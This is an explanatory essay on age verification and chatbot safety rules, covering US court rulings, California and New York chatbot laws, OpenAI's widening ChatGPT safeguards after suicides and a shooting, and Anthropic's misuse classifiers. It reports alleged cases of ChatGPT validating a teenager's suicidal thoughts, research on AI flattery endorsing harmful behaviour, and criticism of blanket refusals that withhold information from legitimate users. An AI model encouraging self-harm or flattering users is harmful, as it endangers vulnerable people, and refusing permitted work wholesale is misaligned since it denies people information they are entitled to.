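California could have answered the complaint about cartoons only by restricting them too or by dropping its restriction altogether. The doctrine therefore favors wider laws or none at all, and it makes a cautious first step the hardest to defend. In practice, though, widening a law may not help. A ban that also covered cartoons would have restricted much more lawful speech and would probably have failed for that reason.

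The Court softened this position in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), upholding a rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign donations but let their committees ask. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a state need not address every aspect of a problem at once, even under strict scrutiny. On this view, a gap matters mainly as evidence that the government is not pursuing its stated aim. This test is better than simply demanding consistency, because a state can pass it by explaining why the area it left out is different.

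### The Texas ruling

The pornography industry challenged the Texas law, and federal judge David Ezra blocked it. Tech Policy Press, a news site, reports that he accepted the aim of protecting children but thought there were "more effective and less restrictive" ways to do it. An appeals court disagreed and applied the most lenient standard, under which a law need only be reasonable. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court applied a standard stricter than the appeals court's but more lenient than Ezra's, and upheld the law six to three.

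Under this standard, called intermediate scrutiny, a law must serve an important interest without being substantially broader than necessary. Justice Clarence Thomas reached it as follows:

1. Some sexual material is obscene for minors, so the First Amendment does not protect their access to it.
2. A state may therefore keep minors from that material, and may check ages to make the ban effective.
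3. Adults do have a right to the material, but proving their age burdens that right only incidentally.
4. An incidental burden calls for intermediate scrutiny.

The choice of standard largely decided the case. Thomas accepted that encouraging parents to install filters might work as well as age checks or better, but Texas no longer had to choose the least restrictive method. The challengers also complained that the law left out search engines and sites with a smaller share of sexual material, but the majority repeated that a state need not address a whole problem at once. The Court was thus nearly as lenient as in *Lee Optical*, even though this case was about speech.

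In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that the Court should have applied strict scrutiny, though she thought the law might well have survived it. In her view, a law triggered by the amount of sexual expression on a website regulates speech directly. She also worried that adults would stay away from lawful sites if they had to hand over information that the operator might sell or hackers might steal.

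The first step of Thomas's argument does not carry over easily to other services. As the Congressional Research Service points out, obscenity is the only kind of speech for which the Court has let legislatures set different content limits for adults and minors. The Court refused to add violence in the video game case. Social media feeds include family photographs and political news, and chatbots help with homework, so age checks on these services can keep minors from speech that the First Amendment protects for them too. An article published by AEI, a conservative think tank, interprets the ruling narrowly but objects that it still makes adults give up their anonymity to exercise a right. The opinion may also support a broader reading that would help defenders of wider laws, in which a law aimed mainly at unprotected speech may incidentally burden protected speech.

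### Social media and app stores

In 2024, before the Court ruled, Florida required age checks on pornography sites and, in the same act, barred children under 14 from holding accounts on social media platforms with addictive features. Both rules restricted access by age to protect children, but they addressed different harms. Pornography laws concern the material children see, while social media laws more often concern the features that keep children using a service.

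New York made this second reason explicit with its SAFE for Kids Act of 2024, which restricts algorithmic feeds for minors whose parents have not consented. The New York State Senate's *Governor Hochul Signs Gounardes and Rozic's Landmark Child Internet Safety Legislation* presented the law as protection from "addictive algorithms". California passed a similar law that year and a stricter one in September 2026. The newer law requires platforms to either remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or bar those users, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site. Governor Gavin Newsom argued that parents "can't compete with the algorithms". The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other digital rights groups had urged him to veto the bill.

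Utah and Texas extended age checks to app stores in 2025. Their laws require a store to verify every customer's age and to obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Supporters mainly argued that this was convenient, since a single check at the store could serve every app. California chose a milder version. From 2027, a parent who sets up a child's device can enter the child's age, and the device tells apps only which of four age brackets the child is in. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that California's law does not require photo ID and contrasts it with the Texas and Utah laws, which critics said violated users' privacy. California can fine companies up to $7,500 for each child affected, but not for honest mistakes.

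Courts have since allowed some of these extensions and blocked others. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a challenge continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the order even though he thought the law was probably unconstitutional. In September a federal appeals court left most of California's 2024 law on feeds in place, blocked its rule on displaying "like" counts, and found the challenge to its age checks premature. In November another appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for younger children during litigation. It applied intermediate scrutiny, as Thomas had, but on the different ground that the law regulates addictive features regardless of content.

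The Texas app store law did worse. Federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. He compared it to requiring every bookshop to check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a child could buy a book. Texas could not rely on the reasoning that had saved its pornography law, because most apps contain nothing obscene for minors. The law was consistent in treating all apps alike, but this breadth was its main weakness. Most of these rulings are early and higher courts can revise them, so they are better evidence of how judges distinguish the cases than of which laws will last.

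### California's two chatbot laws

The demand for chatbot laws grew out of a series of deaths. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) lists Sewell Setzer, whose mother sued the company behind Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who died at 16. Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking their help.

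California's first law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators of "companion chatbots" to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. If an operator knew a user was a minor, it also had to suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The law did not require operators to find out users' ages, so those that never asked could avoid these extra duties.

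In 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or engage in sexual conversation. He called such interactions "abhorrent" but feared that the bill might unintentionally ban minors from all chatbots, and he promised to work on another. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. The two put it on hold after critics objected to its loopholes and to OpenAI writing its own regulations. The veto delayed the extension of age checks to chatbots by a year and changed its form.

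The result was SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. For children, chatbot operators must by default switch off memory of earlier conversations and push notifications. They must also limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support or using excessive flattery. They must also assess risks before release and submit to independent audits. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027.

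Operators can avoid checking ages only by giving everyone the protections meant for children. Users would then not have to show identification, but adults whose age the operator does not know would be subject to the two-hour limit. A company that excludes minors altogether avoids most of the law's requirements, but it still has to check ages to do so.

The law takes its definition of an age check from earlier laws. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that chatbot apps will mostly rely on the age signal created for app stores. When someone uses a chatbot through a web browser, the operator must usually follow the standard in the 2024 social media law instead. Proposed regulations under that law accept facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods, but not a user's own statement of their age. Each earlier law made the next one easier to write and obey, which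 is one of the slippery slope mechanisms Volokh describes.

The committee's staff made a different comparison when they defended an earlier version of the bill, arguing that it generally restricted content that would probably expose an adult to criminal or civil liability for saying it to a child. This argument is strong for sexual conversation and encouragement of suicide, but much weaker for flattery or remembering last week's conversation, which are lawful between people. Justifying those limits requires evidence that a chatbot's flattery or memory does particular damage. The committee cited a study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people's answers did. That result supports concern about flattery but does not establish that a two-hour limit is the remedy.

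Borrowing Sunstein's conclusion, the staff also argued that the First Amendment allows a government to stop an AI system that is "operating on its own." Sunstein cautions that restrictions on what AI systems produce might still violate the rights of human beings, possibly including the people who read the answers. A court that took that view would have to decide whether Adam's Law regulates a product's design or its speech, a question Conway also faced in the Character.AI case.

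### New York's wider definition

New York took a similar path with less hesitation. Its first AI companion law took effect in November 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul reminded companies of it in a letter, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). Two months later, she endorsed a package that would extend mandatory age checks to online gaming and disable some chatbot features for children, according to Pluribus News' *State leaders unveil proposals to strengthen online, AI safety for kids* (2026). On 28 October 2026, she signed a second chatbot law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

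Hochul presented the chatbot bill as building on the SAFE for Kids Act, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. At the signing, she shared a letter from a mother in California whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. She said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

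The law reaches much further than that description. According to the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), it covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" to users. That plainly includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. It then prohibits twelve kinds of feature, among them:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human or experiences human emotions
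- presenting an answer as the chatbot's personal opinion
- flattering the user
- using health or personal information that the user gave in an earlier session
- encouraging secrecy, or facilitating suicide or self-harm

Operators must verify by an approved method that a person is an adult before offering them these features. An adult who declines to prove her age could therefore find that an assistant won't tell her which of two novels it prefers, or can't use what she told it last month about her diabetes. The methods approved for social media are also approved for these features. Until the regulations are in force, operators must offer more than one kind of check, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must also delete the information collected for the check.

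*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, by the Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, in effect accused an earlier version of the bill of scope creep. It argued that the definition covered tutoring tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants, none of which posed the dangers of a companion chatbot. The final law exempts systems that businesses use internally. It also exempts customer service bots and research and technical tools, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. A specialised coding tool may therefore be exempt, but a general assistant that writes code is not.

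There is a good reason for this breadth, since a law limited to apps that advertise friendship would miss ChatGPT and Gemini. California's committee observes that both can act as companions because they use emotional language and can remember earlier conversations. ChatGPT features in several of the lawsuits, though it was not marketed as a companion. This supports covering general assistants when they behave like companions, but it doesn't show that stating an opinion about a novel is dangerous. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, says the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

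### Other states, Congress and other countries

By July 2026, twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law. Eichen and Leong single out Colorado's, which requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. States also face pressure to match one another's laws. Two groups told California's committee that they would support Adam's Law if it borrowed from New York's bill, and the committee suggested that its author consider aligning the two bills. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted the protections to cover adults as well.

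Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would make chatbot providers verify every user's age and would bar minors from AI companions. Levy reported a year later that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI, and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it.

China's rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. According to *China Tightens Rules on AI Companions* (Karoleena, 2026), the rules are meant to prevent overly personal companions, such as virtual girlfriends, boyfriends or relatives, and focus on protecting children.

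| Measure | Main requirement | Does it reach general assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Suicide protocol; extra duties towards known minors | Yes, if they can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| California, Adam's Law (2026) | Check ages or protect everyone; limits on time and memory | As above |
| New York (October 2026) | No "unsafe" features without proof of adulthood | Yes, with narrow exemptions |
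| Colorado (2026) | Age estimation | Yes |
| GUARD Act (proposed) | Age checks; no companions for minors | The age checks do, the ban does not |
| China (July 2026) | Limits on virtual partners and relatives | Aimed at chatbots that act as friends or family |

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. That requirement does not cover chatbots, but industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material from children. Britain has required age checks for online pornography since July 2025. Its Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots, depending on technical features such as whether they search the web or let users share content. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap by applying the act's duties on illegal content to all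 AI chatbots. The promise is a clear case of consistency pressure, and a fairly well-founded one, because the harm to a child does not depend on whether a chatbot can search the web.

### Whether age checks work, and what they cost

The best evidence comes from pornography sites. David Lang and colleagues, in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), compared Google searches in American states with and without age-verification laws. Three months after a law passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51 per cent. Searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48 per cent, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, by 24 per cent. The data suggest that many people moved to sites with fewer safeguards, but they don't distinguish adults from children, so they cannot show how many minors the laws kept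 out. In Britain, VPN apps rose to the top of Apple's download chart after age checks began.

Large services with accounts may be easier to regulate, since users who leave would lose friends, saved conversations or subscriptions. Platforms in Australia had removed about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. That count doesn't show how many children stopped using the platforms, because a child can open another account or watch videos without one.

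Errors are also unavoidable near the age limit. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that estimates age from a face, and the most accurate program was wrong by about three years on average. A service that uses such software to exclude 17-year-olds will also have to ask many people in their early twenties for further proof. Methods that don't use photographs, such as OpenAI's estimates from how people use ChatGPT, also misjudge some users.

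Kagan's worry about hackers was realistic. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users. The contractor held the documents to review appeals about age. Rules that require immediate deletion, as New York's do, reduce this danger if companies obey them. California's age signal reduces it further because it requires no documents, but it depends on parents entering the right age.

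Age-check rules can also restrict lawful access. Pornhub blocked visitors from Texas in 2024 rather than check their ages, so adults lost a site they were entitled to use. The loss from chatbot rules could be greater and harder to see. California's committee reports that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11 per cent do so daily, and it quotes research in which users valued the chatbots for comfort and conversation without judgement. A teenager who can't safely confide in a parent may lose some of that comfort when the chatbot forgets each conversation. Adam's Law makes some allowance for such children. It permits age-appropriate information about abuse, and an operator need not alert a parent to a suicide risk if doing so might put the child in serious danger.

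LAist, in the headline of *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026), asks whether California's new laws will work. The strictest American rules for chatbots do not start until 2027, so legislators adopted them without results from their own states. They had serious evidence of harm, and the case for restricting a chatbot that romances children or encourages suicide depends little on an analogy with pornography. Requiring every adult to prove their age is harder to justify, because legislators took that requirement from earlier laws whose effectiveness was already in doubt and applied it to services that people use for far more of their lives.

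## ChatGPT's rules, from suicide risk to violence and weapons

OpenAI began writing its own safety rules for ChatGPT while legislators were still drafting similar laws for chatbots. It started in 2025 with rules for teenagers at risk of suicide. By the end of October 2026, it had extended them to people who might hurt others, and then to users who had shown no sign of danger but asked about weapons or past attacks. OpenAI could make each change without a vote or a published judgment, so outsiders have to infer its reasons from blog posts, lawsuits and a letter to the Canadian government.

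### The suicide lawsuits and the first rules for teenagers

In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*, a news story from that December, reported that the company denied their allegations. By then it faced several wrongful-death suits. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised new safeguards for teenagers and people in distress. ChatGPT already directed suicidal users to crisis hotlines, but Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

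Parental controls followed in September. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive alerts, but can't read the conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company may alert the parent in the rare cases when software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The alert contains only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe.

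On 18 December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) listed the subjects that call for extra care with teenagers: suicide and self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities and drugs, eating disorders, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. These are mostly dangers to the teenager, not to other people. But OpenAI also committed to putting teen safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals", and that principle is broad enough to support many later additions.

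Meanwhile, OpenAI was starting to use software that predicts a user's age from signals such as conversation topics and when the person is active. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT treats the user as under 18 until they prove otherwise, so limits meant for teenagers also apply to some adults.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an eighteen-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot and killed her mother and stepbrother. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before taking her own life. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

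The most direct evidence of what the company knew is a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy. She gave this account:

1. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account.
2. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.
3. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules.
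4. It did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".
5. The user also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

O'Leary did not describe the conversations or any disagreement among the staff, but Giansante reports in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that the flagged messages described scenarios involving gun violence, and that some employees urged the company to alert the police. Who overruled them is in dispute, and no court has yet ruled on the question. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that lawsuits filed by September 2026 blame OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, and that the company denies this. British Columbia has also sued, and Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School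 Shooting* (2026) says the province blames chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria for telling the police some months before O'Leary's letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers no longer needed to see a target, a weapon and a time in the chat. The company now looks for an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" rather than the imminent "planning" it looked for in June 2025. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it under the new criteria.

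She did not mention reviewing older cases. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Solomon soon asked the company to reassess a year of flagged messages, and that Altman told him the work was under way. This demand for consistency was reasonable, because a user OpenAI flagged before the change could be just as dangerous as one it flagged afterwards.

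The shooting is strong evidence that the old threshold could miss a killer, but it doesn't show by itself that the threshold was too high. A lower threshold would also have caught some users who had similar conversations and never hurt anyone, and nobody has published how many such users there were.

### From danger to oneself to danger to others

In July 2026 OpenAI extended its parent alerts to violence, announcing in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that it would also tell parents if it had deactivated a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts. The a fortiori argument is that if parents should know their child may be suicidal, they have even more reason to know their child has threatened to kill people, since more lives may be at stake and the victims have no say in it.

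The original reason carries over well, because in both cases a parent may be able to talk to the child, find help or lock up a gun. Telling a parent also usually harms a teenager less than telling the police. Signs of distress can be enough to trigger an alert about self-harm, but the July alert required OpenAI to have already closed the account. That caution makes sense because teenagers often mention killing when they discuss games, films or history, though it also means the alert may arrive late.

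OpenAI's published criterion for contacting the police covers harm to others but does not mention suicide. There is good reason for this difference, because a suicidal person needs help, and armed officers at the door may frighten or endanger them. Extending police referrals to self-harm would require evidence that they help, even though a critic could call the current policy inconsistent.

### The therapist's duty to protect

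Courts worked on a similar problem half a century ago. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

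In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, or who should conclude it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist may have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps, even if that means disclosing what the patient said in confidence.

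Californian judges then limited the duty in two ways. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeals court ruled that a psychiatrist was not liable for failing to warn parents that their daughter might kill herself, because the duty protects other people from assault. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the California Supreme Court found no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill a child, without naming one, and who killed a child within a day of his release. OpenAI goes further on both points, since it alerts parents to possible self-harm and may call the police about a user who has named no target.

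Giansante makes the comparison with health professionals and adds that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism. No Canadian law placed a similar duty on OpenAI, so the company set its own threshold and faced no penalty for getting it wrong. The analogy holds in that people confide in a chatbot much as they do in a therapist, and the company may know of a danger that the victim cannot see. The company's responsibility may be greater in one respect, because its product answers the user and could help with a plan.

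But a therapist meets the patient, can ask questions and knows some of the person's history. A reviewer at OpenAI reads messages from a stranger who may be joking or writing a novel. Therapists also have established professional standards to guide them, while nobody has yet agreed on standards for reviewing chats.

The largest difference is scale. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million, or about 1,000 people, is planning serious violence. Software that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand would flag 900 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones. If human reviewers kept every correct flag and dismissed 99.9 per cent of the false ones, they would still report about 1,000 harmless people alongside the 900 dangerous ones. A therapist with a hundred patients who made mistakes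 at the same rates would rarely report anyone wrongly. A legal duty for AI companies would therefore need to address how accurate detection must be, which *Tarasoff* left to professional judgement.

### The changes of October 2026

OpenAI announced a wider set of limits on 30 October 2026 and said they would begin to take effect within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes them in detail. Some limits depend on what a user has said, and others only on the user's age or the topic.

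| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers it | Does it need a sign of danger in the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alert about self-harm (2025) | Linked teenagers | Signs of acute distress | Yes |
| Police referral (current criteria) | Everyone | Imminent and credible risk to others | Yes |
| Parent alert about violence (July 2026) | Linked teenagers | Account closed over violent threats or acts | Yes |
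| More cautious answers (October 2026) | Everyone | Warning signs in recent chats | Yes, but OpenAI is working to drop this condition for predicted minors |
| Ended chats and paused accounts (October 2026) | Everyone | Apparent fixation on violence | Yes, though a weaker one than a threat |
| Less practical detail on weapons and security systems (October 2026) | Teenagers | The user's age and the topic | No |
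| Less detail on past mass attacks (October 2026) | Everyone | The topic | No |

The rule on fixation extends the earlier approach most directly. If someone keeps returning to the idea of seriously harming another person, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats. OpenAI has not published a definition of fixation. A crime novelist, or a frightened person asking about a violent former partner, might also keep bringing up serious violence. Ending the chat could also cut off a troubled user when ChatGPT might have calmed them down or directed them to help.

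The weapons limit for teenagers is a larger step. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026), existing rules already banned help with planning violence and restricted help that could let teenagers find or obtain weapons. Under the new limit, ChatGPT withholds practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers even when nothing suggests that they mean harm, presumably because some attackers hide their intentions and a system that responds only to warning signs will miss them. This is a serious argument, but it would also apply to adults and to many other dangerous subjects. The limit also affects teenagers who hunt with their families or want to understand how an alarm works. Teenagers can still ask how to prevent violence or find support.

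Age is also a rough guide to danger. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was eighteen when she killed, so a limit for minors would no longer have applied to her. After the shooting, local chambers of commerce asked governments to keep under-16s off AI tools, but she must have been at least seventeen when OpenAI flagged her account.

For past mass attacks, OpenAI dropped both conditions. ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct an attack, give details of the weapons and how the attacker obtained them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". In April, OpenAI had said it aimed to allow neutral questions about violence for "factual, historical, educational, or preventive reasons", while leaving out operational instructions. Six months later, a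 historian or a school's security adviser can no longer get some of that detail by explaining why they need it.

The most plausible justification for the rule is preventing imitation, since some attackers study earlier attacks and may try to outdo them. The ban on comparing death tolls fits that concern well. It is less clear how much harm the rule prevents, because OpenAI applies it even to details available elsewhere online. ChatGPT can collect and organise scattered facts much faster than a search engine, so withholding them may slow an attacker down, but a determined one can still read news reports and official inquiries. People can still ask ChatGPT how an attack affected its victims and which warning signs came before it. Researchers also need an accurate account of how the attack happened, which the rule doesn't allow.

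### Do the earlier protections work?

Three weeks before OpenAI announced these changes, a test raised doubts about the self-harm rules they built on. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts, some before and some after OpenAI launched a special version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026, using the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts both times. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safer.

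ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not explain methods of suicide or self-harm. But after the launch it failed to suggest outside help in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations where the testers thought it should. Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only about accounts with weeks of such conversations. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged this.

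OpenAI disputed the findings in detail. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports its three main replies:

- Much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teenage accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.
- Age prediction deliberately relies on several signals, not just a stated age, and can take up to two weeks. Users get some extra protection in the meantime.
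- The company's own, larger data show that under-18 users saw hotline information more often during the period of the test.

The point about linking could explain the missing alerts on new accounts, and it fits the institute's finding that older accounts did produce alerts. It is less reassuring for a parent who has just linked an account because of an urgent worry. The delay in age prediction may be a sensible way to avoid mistakes, and the institute's "many days" of testing might not have covered the full two weeks. The hotline figures are weaker evidence, since they could rise because more teenagers talked about suicide, and they don't show how often ChatGPT missed someone who needed help. OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by letting outsiders repeat the test on accounts that had been linked for at least a day.

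Both sides have a stake in the result. OpenAI is defending its product, and Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute says it has full editorial independence, and its harsh verdict on a funder supports that claim. The test did not cover the new violence rules, but those rules depend on some of the same systems, including age prediction. If age prediction misses a teenager who registers as an adult, ChatGPT will also fail to apply the limit on weapons.

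### Referrals, privacy and missing figures

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or roughly one for every five million weekly users. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not give an earlier figure or reveal how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without that information, the total could reflect careful selection or many missed threats.

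One of OpenAI's two example cases shows why accuracy matters. Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information on. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If he was planning a murder, the referral may have saved a child's life. But a court would need the replies to judge whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he was writing fiction. The dates imply an arrest around 20 June, so this referral cannot be one of the 200 made from July onwards.

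OpenAI publishes more exact figures on other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 146 government requests for user content. American law requires companies to report child abuse images they find, and the images themselves are illegal. Violent conversations are harder to classify, which makes published error rates more important. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, but has not said that it will include error rates, the number of chats ended or the number of adults mistakenly treated as teenagers.

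Privacy advocates object to the monitoring itself. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Troubled people may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it may report them. Justice William Clark similarly warned in his dissent in *Tarasoff* that patients would avoid treatment or hide violent thoughts, and that violence might increase as a result. A chatbot is not treatment, so the loss may be smaller, but some users have nobody else they are willing to tell.

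Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions whether safety and privacy must always conflict, while acknowledging that people have used child safety as a "cudgel" against privacy. The October changes support this doubt. A limit on a topic can intrude less on privacy than a search for warning signs, because it requires no judgement about the person asking. However, it restricts free inquiry by withholding information from everyone.

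### Pressure from lawsuits and governments

Legal pressure also gave OpenAI a reason to widen its rules, and it may have mattered more than consistency. Eight American state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its "industry-leading age-specific protections". It announced the new limits sixteen days after the eight states sued, although that doesn't prove the suits prompted them. British Columbia also wants a court to order changes in how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

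Two Canadian academics, Owen and Hayes (2026), also argued from consistency. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, they urged ministers two weeks after the shooting to include chatbots in a planned law on online harms. They were asking to extend a rule that did not yet exist, because Parliament had twice failed to pass such a law, according to Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*.

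Lawsuits can also push a company to add restrictions, even if no one compares one danger with another. A family that loses a child can sue over a missed warning, and courts have begun to let some product liability claims against chatbot makers proceed. A student who can't get an answer about a past attack has no comparable claim and will probably look elsewhere. OpenAI therefore has a strong financial reason to add restrictions and a much weaker one to check whether it has added too many.

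## Misuse filters on frontier models, from biological weapons to hacking and AI development

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a new model classifiers that covered only biological weapons. This put it in much the same position as the imaginary company that filtered questions about biological weapons but not hacking. By June 2026 it had added filters for hacking, almost all of biology, and AI development. Because Anthropic sells frontier models, the most capable of their time, it had to decide on each extension with little evidence of how people would misuse abilities that earlier models lacked.

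### A narrow filter on biological weapons

Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to release a model that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed this threshold. It had not established that the model did, but Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic added that it might switch the protections off again if further testing showed that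 the model didn't need them.

The central protection was a set of classifiers. Hash matching would have been useless here, because people can word a request for help in countless ways. Anthropic built and used the classifiers as follows:

1. Staff wrote down which uses to prohibit, which were acceptable but close to the danger, and which were clearly acceptable. Anthropic calls this document a constitution.
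2. They used the constitution to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind.
3. They trained language models on these examples to block the prohibited kind and let the others through.
4. While a customer uses Claude, the classifiers read both the requests and the answers, and they stop an answer that falls in the prohibited group.

The classifiers work alongside the refusals that Claude itself learned in training.

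Anthropic kept the filter narrow because experts had told it that making such a weapon takes a long series of difficult steps, any of which can fail. An AI model would therefore add most to the risk by helping someone through the whole process over many conversations, while a single fact that anyone can look up adds little. Anthropic did not aim to block questions about facts such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, although the classifiers often blocked them anyway. A narrow filter also disrupts fewer legitimate users. From the start, Anthropic could exempt organisations it had vetted.

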